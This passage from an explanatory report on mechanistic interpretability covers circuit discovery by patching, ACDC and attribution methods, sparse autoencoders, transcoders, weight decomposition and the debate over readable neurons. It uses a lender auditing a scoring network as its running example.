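2. Run the original sentence again with h set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its original value. The MLPs recompute their outputs as usual.
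3. Record the input that r would receive in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the input to r, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from h to r that passes through them. Wang and colleagues averaged the results for each path over more than 200 sentence pairs.

### The 26 heads behind "Mary"

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first looked for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. A head *attends* to a token when it draws on that token strongly.

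| Class | Heads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Reach the same result by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
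| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute when the name movers are missing |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Patching identified which heads to examine, but Wang and colleagues needed other experiments to work out what each class of head does.

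To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues path-patched every head's direct connection to the logits. The logit difference fell sharply when they patched heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at the position of a name and passed it through a head's weights, as if the head had attended only to that position. For the name movers, the name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98% with the sign reversed. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong.

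Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid, so Wang and colleagues replaced their activations with ones from sentences in which one or both of these signals pointed to the wrong person.

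| Signals from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Name and position both correct | 3.55 |
| Position correct, name random | 2.45 |
| Name correct, position reversed | −0.99 |
| Both reversed | −3.16 |

The position signal matters more than the name signal. The results fit the formula 2.31·p + 0.99·n quite well, where p represents the position signal and n the name signal. Each is 1 when the signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and n is 0 for a random name. The heads mostly pass on information about a position in the sentence. When both signals are reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

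Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and patching into the keys of the induction heads identified the previous token heads. Wang and colleagues checked these roles on sequences of random tokens, where the heads showed the same attention patterns. The evidence for these roles is weaker than for the name movers. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 spread their attention widely, and for lack of time Wang and colleagues left out further checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. They selected the backup heads by removing the name movers and keeping the eight strongest remaining heads outside the other classes, with a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary.

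### ACDC

This took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. The user supplies the clean and corrupted prompts, the network's graph G and a threshold τ. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Start with the whole graph, H = G, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. For each component, take its incoming edges one at a time. Replace the edge's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, which gives a smaller graph H_new.
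3. If D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Return what remains of H.

D_KL(G‖H) is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the reduced graph's. ACDC tests each edge with the edges it has already removed still missing, so the order of the tests can change the result, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already analysed by hand. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. The earlier researchers had also found all 68, which included all five types of component in their circuit. On the IOI task, with 50 sentences from a single template, a run took eight minutes on one A100 processor and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues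 had found.

The seventeen missing heads show how much ACDC's results depend on the threshold. ACDC left out the negative name movers at τ = 0.0575 but found them at τ = 0.00398, where it kept 443 edges and also included heads that Wang and colleagues had not. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because removing those heads improves that measure.

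No single type of ablation was best. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known rules, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly with corrupted activations. In the program-documentation model, zeros gave far worse results than corrupted activations.

### Attribution patching

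ACDC may need a separate run of the model for each of the 32,491 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the measure:

L(edge corrupted) − L(clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

L is the measure, and e_clean and e_corr are the edge's activations on the two prompts. The activations come from two *forward passes*, each of which runs the model from input to output. A single *backward pass* computes all the gradients. A component's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so all edges into the same input share a gradient. The analyst ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimates and keeps the top ones.

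The estimate assumes the measure changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose a single activation a falls from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one.

| Measure L | True change | Gradient at a = 1 | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 |
| min(2a, 1) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | (0 − 1) × 0 = 0 |
| a² | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 |

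The estimate is exact for 2a. For min(2a, 1), the measure has *saturated*, meaning that it stays at 1 until a falls below 0.5. The gradient at a = 1 is therefore zero, and the analyst would discard a component whose removal takes the measure from 1 to 0. For a², the estimate finds the component but gives twice its true effect. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so all its gradients are zero there and plain attribution patching can't rank the components.

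Hanna and colleagues deal with saturation by applying integrated gradients to edges. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the clean and corrupted inputs:

score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v

Here z and z′ are the numerical representations of the clean and corrupted prompts, and z_u and z′_u are the sending component's outputs on them. The method takes the gradient at the input of the receiving component v. In the saturated example, if a moves in a straight line with the input, five steps give gradients of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. These average 0.8, so the estimate is −0.8, much closer to the true −1. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. A slower variant blends the activations layer by layer instead of blending the inputs.

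The table compares approximate costs for one batch of prompts in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC | Up to 32,500 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, 5 steps | 5, plus runs to record activations | 5 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, 5 steps in each of 12 layers | 60 | 60 |

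Attribution patching, a fast estimate of true patching, works surprisingly well. In the small program-documentation model, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates were only weakly related to the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and about twice too large on average. Yet it matched the circuits people found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. An analyst who only wants to know which edges to keep doesn't need accurate effect sizes, as long as the important edges rank near the top. Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to discard most of the network and then running ACDC on the rest.

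*MIB*, a benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), shows that exact patching also has limits. They ran each method on several models, compared its circuits with the full model at ten sizes, and combined the gaps into a score where 0 is best and random circuits get about 0.7. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02, and both attribution patching and EAP-IG scored 0.03. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a model about four times larger, exact patching scored 0.49, attribution patching 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain its poor score on Qwen. They also note that measuring each edge separately may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

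EAP-IG did best on average, but plain attribution patching was slightly better in Llama 3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of school science questions. The type of ablation often mattered more than the method. When Mueller and colleagues used mean activations instead of corrupted ones, attribution patching's score on GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. Their test also uses corrupted activations, so it favours circuits found with them.

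### Newer methods and larger models

For models with billions of parameters, the quality of the linear estimate becomes more important because exact patching is too slow to check it everywhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to the patched component itself. Their correction adds the next term of the approximation:

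estimated change = ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the measure. For the a² example, this gives −2 + 1 = −1, the true change. For the saturated example it adds nothing, because the curve is flat at the starting point, so Zhang and Wang also offer a version that moves in several steps. The size of the correction relative to the first estimate serves as a warning, and for a² it is 0.5.

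One proposed method screens all components with attribution patching, flags those with a high warning score, and corrects only these. Correcting each flagged component takes one forward and two backward passes. Tests covered models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For models of 8 billion parameters and above, integrated gradients is estimated to take about 25 days per task on one processor. On Llama 3.1 8B, five correction steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

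*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the backward pass, which takes little compute, but changes how gradients flow through the network by replacing integrated gradients with a method called RelP. It works with individual neurons and includes tests on Llama 3.1 models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also looks for circuits of neurons, using CircuitLasso, a method that does not rely on interventions. Whether CircuitLasso takes less compute than EAP-IG depends on how many places in the model the analyst includes. Avoiding interventions may make the results less accurate, since an older method that also avoids them, by linking components whose outputs and inputs are similar, did much worse than attribution patching in most of Mueller and colleagues' tests.

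Other researchers select components together instead of scoring each one alone. In *IBCircuit* (2026), Bian, Niu and colleagues optimise the whole circuit at once so that it keeps only the information the task requires. Their method doesn't require the analyst to design corrupted activations. On the IOI and number-comparison tasks, they report circuits that are smaller and match the model more closely than those found by recent rival methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also accounts for interactions between components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, reports simpler improvements from combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

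The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit for modular arithmetic in Llama-70B with 8,923 edges, which preserves 82% of the behaviour and took just under eight hours to find. ACDC ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The preserved share fell steadily as models got larger, from 97% in GPT-2 small. Modular arithmetic is also a much more clearly defined task than assessing a job application. For more varied tasks, such as school science questions, the evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters. These are small compared with the leading commercial models, whose weights outsiders usually can't obtain.

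The main obstacle may be building well-formed prompt pairs rather than computing power. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for models with several billion parameters, identifies this as the practical bottleneck and the reason the field relies on the same few tasks. The toolkit uses templates to generate pairs from a user's own data. A lender can build pairs more easily because an application form has fixed fields, and the lender can change one without disturbing the others. A typical scoring network is also small enough to patch exactly.

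### Places in the network and their content

A circuit accounts for the difference between two sets of prompts. If the clean prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the corrupted one asks about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that distinguish the two politicians. Components that detect a question about political leaders, or that prepare the model to name a country, have the same activations on both prompts, so patching misses them even if the answer depends on them. Wang and colleagues also left all the MLPs in place, so the 26 heads in their circuit can't complete the sentence without the MLPs.

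The findings also hold only for the kind of prompt in the experiment. Wang and colleagues knew that the circuit relies on repeated names, so they repeated the other name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Knowing the circuit had helped them predict this failure, but the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the original sentences did not cover.

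A circuit identifies components without showing what they do, which is its most important limitation for anyone writing an explanation. Researchers could describe heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 as "a pointer to the repeated name" only after separate experiments with altered names and positions. An analyst also cannot safely borrow a description from another task. Researchers knew induction heads as components that continue a repeated sequence, but in this circuit their output mainly indicates where "John" first appeared.

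The lender with the two applications would face the same problem. If copying a few activations from one run to the other changes the score, the lender has found where the name affects the result. Those activations could represent ethnic origin or how rare the name is in the training data. To separate these possibilities, the lender would need further pairs, such as a rare and a common name from the same ethnic group.

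## Reading features and circuits in large language models

Comparing another pair of names tests only one suspicion at a time. The lender would learn more from units that each stand for one recognisable thing, because it could check which were active for an applicant without first guessing what to look for. Heads and neurons don't reliably work like this, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things and one computation can run across several heads. Since 2023, much of the field has therefore trained a second model to find better units inside the first. Other researchers divide up the weights or train networks that are simpler from the start. Since October 2026, several have argued that neurons were good units all along.

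### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a long list, its *dictionary*:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i, with every f_i ≥ 0

Each d_i is a direction of length 1, f_i is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, and a small network that calculates each f_i from x, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

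The first term measures how much of the activation the reconstruction misses. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder uses few features. The analyst sets λ, which controls how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, spaced evenly around a circle, the first of which is (1, 0). The three directions add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both the first direction alone and twice the first plus one of each of the others. Both reconstructions are exact, but with λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so training favours the one with a single feature. The penalty also introduces a small error. Setting f_1 to 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. The total, 0.19, is lower than 0.2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength.

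The formula doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that the sparsest description is also one that people can read, and it often is. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2023, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

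However, the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. A lender might find one feature for "missed payments" with a small dictionary and a dozen with a large one, each with a fraction of the effect. If the lender reported only features whose effect was above some cut-off, missed payments could drop out of the report even though the network hadn't changed.

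The reconstruction is also worse than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a good autoencoder's output replaces the activations at one point in a language model, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Published results often obscure this loss because they report the rise in prediction error, and a small rise can cancel the gains from a great deal of training. Analysts who want to follow a computation through the whole model have to make such replacements at many layers, which can add to the damage.

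### From transcoders to a graph of one prompt

An autoencoder shows which features are active at one point without showing how the network computed them. A *transcoder* replaces a computation instead. It takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, with sparse features in between:

minimise ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ f_i

The analyst can then trace how one feature affects the next without examining thousands of neurons. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes the description shorter when a network does the same job gradually over several layers.

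Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build *attribution graphs*, which they described in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. A graph covers one prompt, and its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. To build one, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, including how strongly each attention head draws on each token.
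2. Build a *replacement model*, in which transcoder features take the place of every MLP. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token, add an *error node* that supplies the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each node contributes directly to each later one.
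5. Prune the graph by discarding the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output, directly or through others.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Step 4 is simple because step 2 has fixed everything that would make the connections between features nonlinear. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

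contribution = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. In an invented case, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2 to a later "Austin" feature. A "name a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node −0.2, so the total input is 3. The researchers can interpret the first two numbers, but the third only records that the transcoder got something wrong.

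Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the influence on the output. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. The groups and their labels are the researchers' own interpretation.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly, or it might first identify the state and then its capital.

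The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that favour "Austin". A weaker connection runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

If the model takes the two-step route, replacing its representation of Texas with that of another state should make it name that state's capital. The researchers recorded the features that stood for California in a prompt about Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". Using features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain these answers.

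"Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. An authority that suspects a lender's network of inferring ethnic origin would likewise look for a concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. A swap like this one would test that suspicion much better than the feature's label would.

### How much the graphs cover

| Model | What the analysts replaced | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
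| GPT-4 | One layer's activations, with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features | Predictions as good as those of a GPT-4 trained with about 10% of the computing power |
| An 18-layer research model at Anthropic | Every MLP, with up to 10 million transcoder features | The same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Every MLP, with up to 30 million transcoder features | Graphs that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried |

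The figure of one half refers to the replacement model without error nodes. If a company used that model to explain its decisions, half the time it would be explaining a result that its own model might not give. Error nodes restore the right output for the prompt being studied, but only by adding back whatever the features do not explain.

The figure of a quarter is a judgement by the researchers who built the method, about prompts they had chosen. Their judgement is honest, but the failures matter here because nobody chooses which applicants will ask for an explanation. Anthropic said at the time that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and a job application runs to hundreds of words.

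The graph also doesn't explain attention. It shows that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but it takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't show why the heads attended to that word. For a tool that ranks job applicants, this may leave out the answer we need, such as why the model drew on a gap in someone's employment but not on the explanation two lines below. Anthropic published an extension later in 2025 that breaks attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features.

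GPT-4 is probably the largest commercial model in the table, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size. The GPT-4 result covers only one layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best-documented commercial model for which researchers have traced whole computations from input to output. It was the smallest model in its family, and Anthropic has since released far more capable ones.

### Dividing up the weights

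The AI Act's "relevance of the different parameters" probably doesn't refer to weights, but a few researchers are working on what it would require if it did. They criticize transcoders for being different functions from the network they approximate, which makes it hard to relate an explanation to the weights that do the computing. *Parameter decomposition* divides the weights themselves into pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on any given input, and that each be as simple as possible.

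The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, worked on toy models. Its stochastic successor was applied to no more than a single layer of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) were the first to decompose a full language model, using a method they call VPD. The model, which they trained themselves, has only four layers and 67 million parameters.

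VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

A piece, or *subcomponent*, detects one pattern V_c in the incoming activations and writes one direction U_c in response. Each subcomponent spans the whole matrix, so many subcomponents share each weight. This is another reason a list of "important weights" would mean little.

A second network estimates the *causal importance* g of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should not change the output. This has to hold for every combination of unimportant subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an analyst who removes all supposedly irrelevant parts at once would dismiss both. VPD classifies both as important because removing either one alone would change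 the score.

The rule doesn't always give a unique answer, though. In the bank's three-unit network, either h1 or h2 is enough for the approval. If only the decision has to stay the same, an analyst can mark either unit as the important one.

There are far too many combinations to test them all, so VPD tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones. The model used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The number used hardly depends on the analyst's settings. When Braun and colleagues offered VPD up to four times as many subcomponents, it used about as many as before, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries split their features. VPD also handles attention. In one layer, a subcomponent that responds to "is" and similar verbs interacts with another that responds to "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it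 is". The pair works mainly through one head and partly through a second, so an analyst who studied the heads separately would see only fragments of it. The pair also often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the continuation of the prompt "The princess lost". The researchers looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction twice, once with the search for damaging combinations and once without it.

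| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with all others removed | Probability under the most damaging partial removal found |
|---|---|---|
| 150, found with the search | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6, found without it | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

Braun and colleagues, who don't claim to understand all 150, conclude that the six are sufficient for the output but far from a full account of it. The six are an attractive explanation because some carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the rest detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun after it. They also work for "The lady lost". But a graph that predicts "her" more confidently than the model itself evidently omits something, such as the parts that make other words more likely. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever analysts pick out a subnetwork without searching for damaging combinations, which covers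 much of the literature on circuits.

VPD also reconstructs the original model imperfectly. When the analyst removes the unimportant subcomponents, the rest predicts text only as well as the original model did after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the method of removal. A longer search can find combinations of removals that ruin the output completely. Braun and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but it is unclear how much it should withstand. VPD was initially more accurate than transcoders for a given number of units, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective.

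In a note on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. They may well be right, but the largest model in the published evidence is about half the size of GPT-2 small. This limit matters less for a lender with a small scoring network, because the method applies to any architecture and such a network may have fewer weights than the one Braun and colleagues have already decomposed.

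### Networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to read. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described language models in which each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands. After every training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

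The researchers then removed parts until they had the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. Averaged over a set of simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A reader can follow every connection in the circuit for this task: an early layer detects quotation marks and whether they are single or double, and a later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

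A sparse model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model with the same ability. OpenAI also found it hard to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. Developers are therefore unlikely to build a leading assistant this way soon.

A credit-scoring network is small enough that a thousandfold increase in cost might be affordable. OpenAI tested text prediction, not scoring, so we can only guess whether the network would become readable. A lender willing to retrain its model to make it readable should also consider a scorecard or a small decision tree, which needs no interpretability research.

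### Results on practical tasks

Features that are easy to interpret may still work badly in practice. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. The team compared classifiers built on a few autoencoder features with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on activations with labelled examples. The probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests that weren't in its training data, while the autoencoder-based classifiers generalised noticeably worse. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

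This result is strong evidence against using features to look for something already known. An authority that wants to check for ethnic origin, and has a sample of applicants whose origin it knows, should start with a probe. But a probe can detect only what its labels describe, and it can't show that the network uses that information. Features can suggest things that nobody thought to label, as they did in Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, although in the AuditBench experiments they helped less than good questioning.

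### The argument that networks are "already clean"

Dictionaries and weight decompositions are both based on the belief that neurons are unreadable. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief at OpenAI, where he worked on some of the best-known examples, but he withdrew it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that also employs Braun and colleagues.

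Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. The model's last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of different kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they mix unrelated things.

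He estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes much of the apparent mixing of functions to neurons expanding from one idea to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

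He stresses that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses the analyst includes. As with dictionary size, the analyst's choice affects the result, and grouping responses more generously yields more clean neurons. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives detailed measurements for a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate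 the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of what the researchers considered the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

Telling relevant passages from random text is an easy test, since the explanation "Colorado" would pass it even for a neuron that responds to some narrower aspect of Colorado. The simulation is more demanding and more impressive. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

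In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) independently checked the first result by allowing the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models and measuring how many neurons each had to keep. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for a single token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also points out that the Goodfire experiment left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

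So even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, an account of one token in the largest Gemma model would be 286,000 lines long. An explanation of one output needs fewer lines, because most of those neurons help with other possible predictions, and methods such as attribution patching can rank the rest. Someone still has to show that the short list is enough, because an incomplete list can be convincing, as the six subcomponents for "her" were.

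Some of the disagreement comes from describing neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead examined what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron's activations didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Individual facts usually depended on many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

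In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found similar results for sparse autoencoders, which, unlike neurons, require extra training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models.

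Superposition may also occur in some parts of a network but not others. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where far more information has to fit into a few hundred or thousand numbers. She does not expect it in the neurons, because the interference would be too great. She cites the VPD results, in which the MLPs used fewer subcomponents than they have neurons. If she is right, a lender could read its network's neurons directly but would still need learned features to describe what passes between layers.

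Other researchers think Cammarata's conclusions go too far. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Cammarata is estimating how many neurons have a nameable job, while Hilton is estimating how much anyone understands about what they compute together. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far.

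Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. That is a reason to wait for replications, and the first one has confirmed part of the claim. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next. Goodfire was more cautious in 2025. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* named financial decisions as a use for such tools but added that "nobody knows exactly how much model behavior can be explained in the limit".

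testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results depend on which texts the researchers study. Interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody anticipated, and a neuron's description comes from texts that somebody already had. A neuron that responds to surnames in ordinary web text may do something else when a bank's form places a surname next to an income and a postcode. The lender would need to check the description on its own applications before relying on it.

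## Testing whether a circuit is the right one

Even if every neuron description holds up on the lender's own applications, the lender still has to show that the parts on its list produce the model's decisions and that the list leaves nothing out. Most of the tests for this go back to Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. None is compulsory, so an examiner has to decide which to demand. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) complain in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no widely enforced standard for auditing experiments.

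### Faithfulness

The first test is whether the circuit works on its own. The analyst ablates everything outside the circuit C, runs what remains, and compares the result with the full model M. Wang and colleagues used the average logit difference F and calculated the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

For their 26 heads the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead for "Mary".

Newer work often uses a normalised score, such as the one in the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues:

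f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. For example, an invented network has a logit difference of −1 when every component is ablated. Part A adds 3, part B adds 2 and part N subtracts 1, so the full model reaches 3.

| Parts in the circuit | Logit difference | Normalised score | Simple share of the full model's 3 |
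|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| A, B | 4 | 125% | 133% |
| A | 2 | 75% | 67% |
| None | −1 | 0% | −33% |
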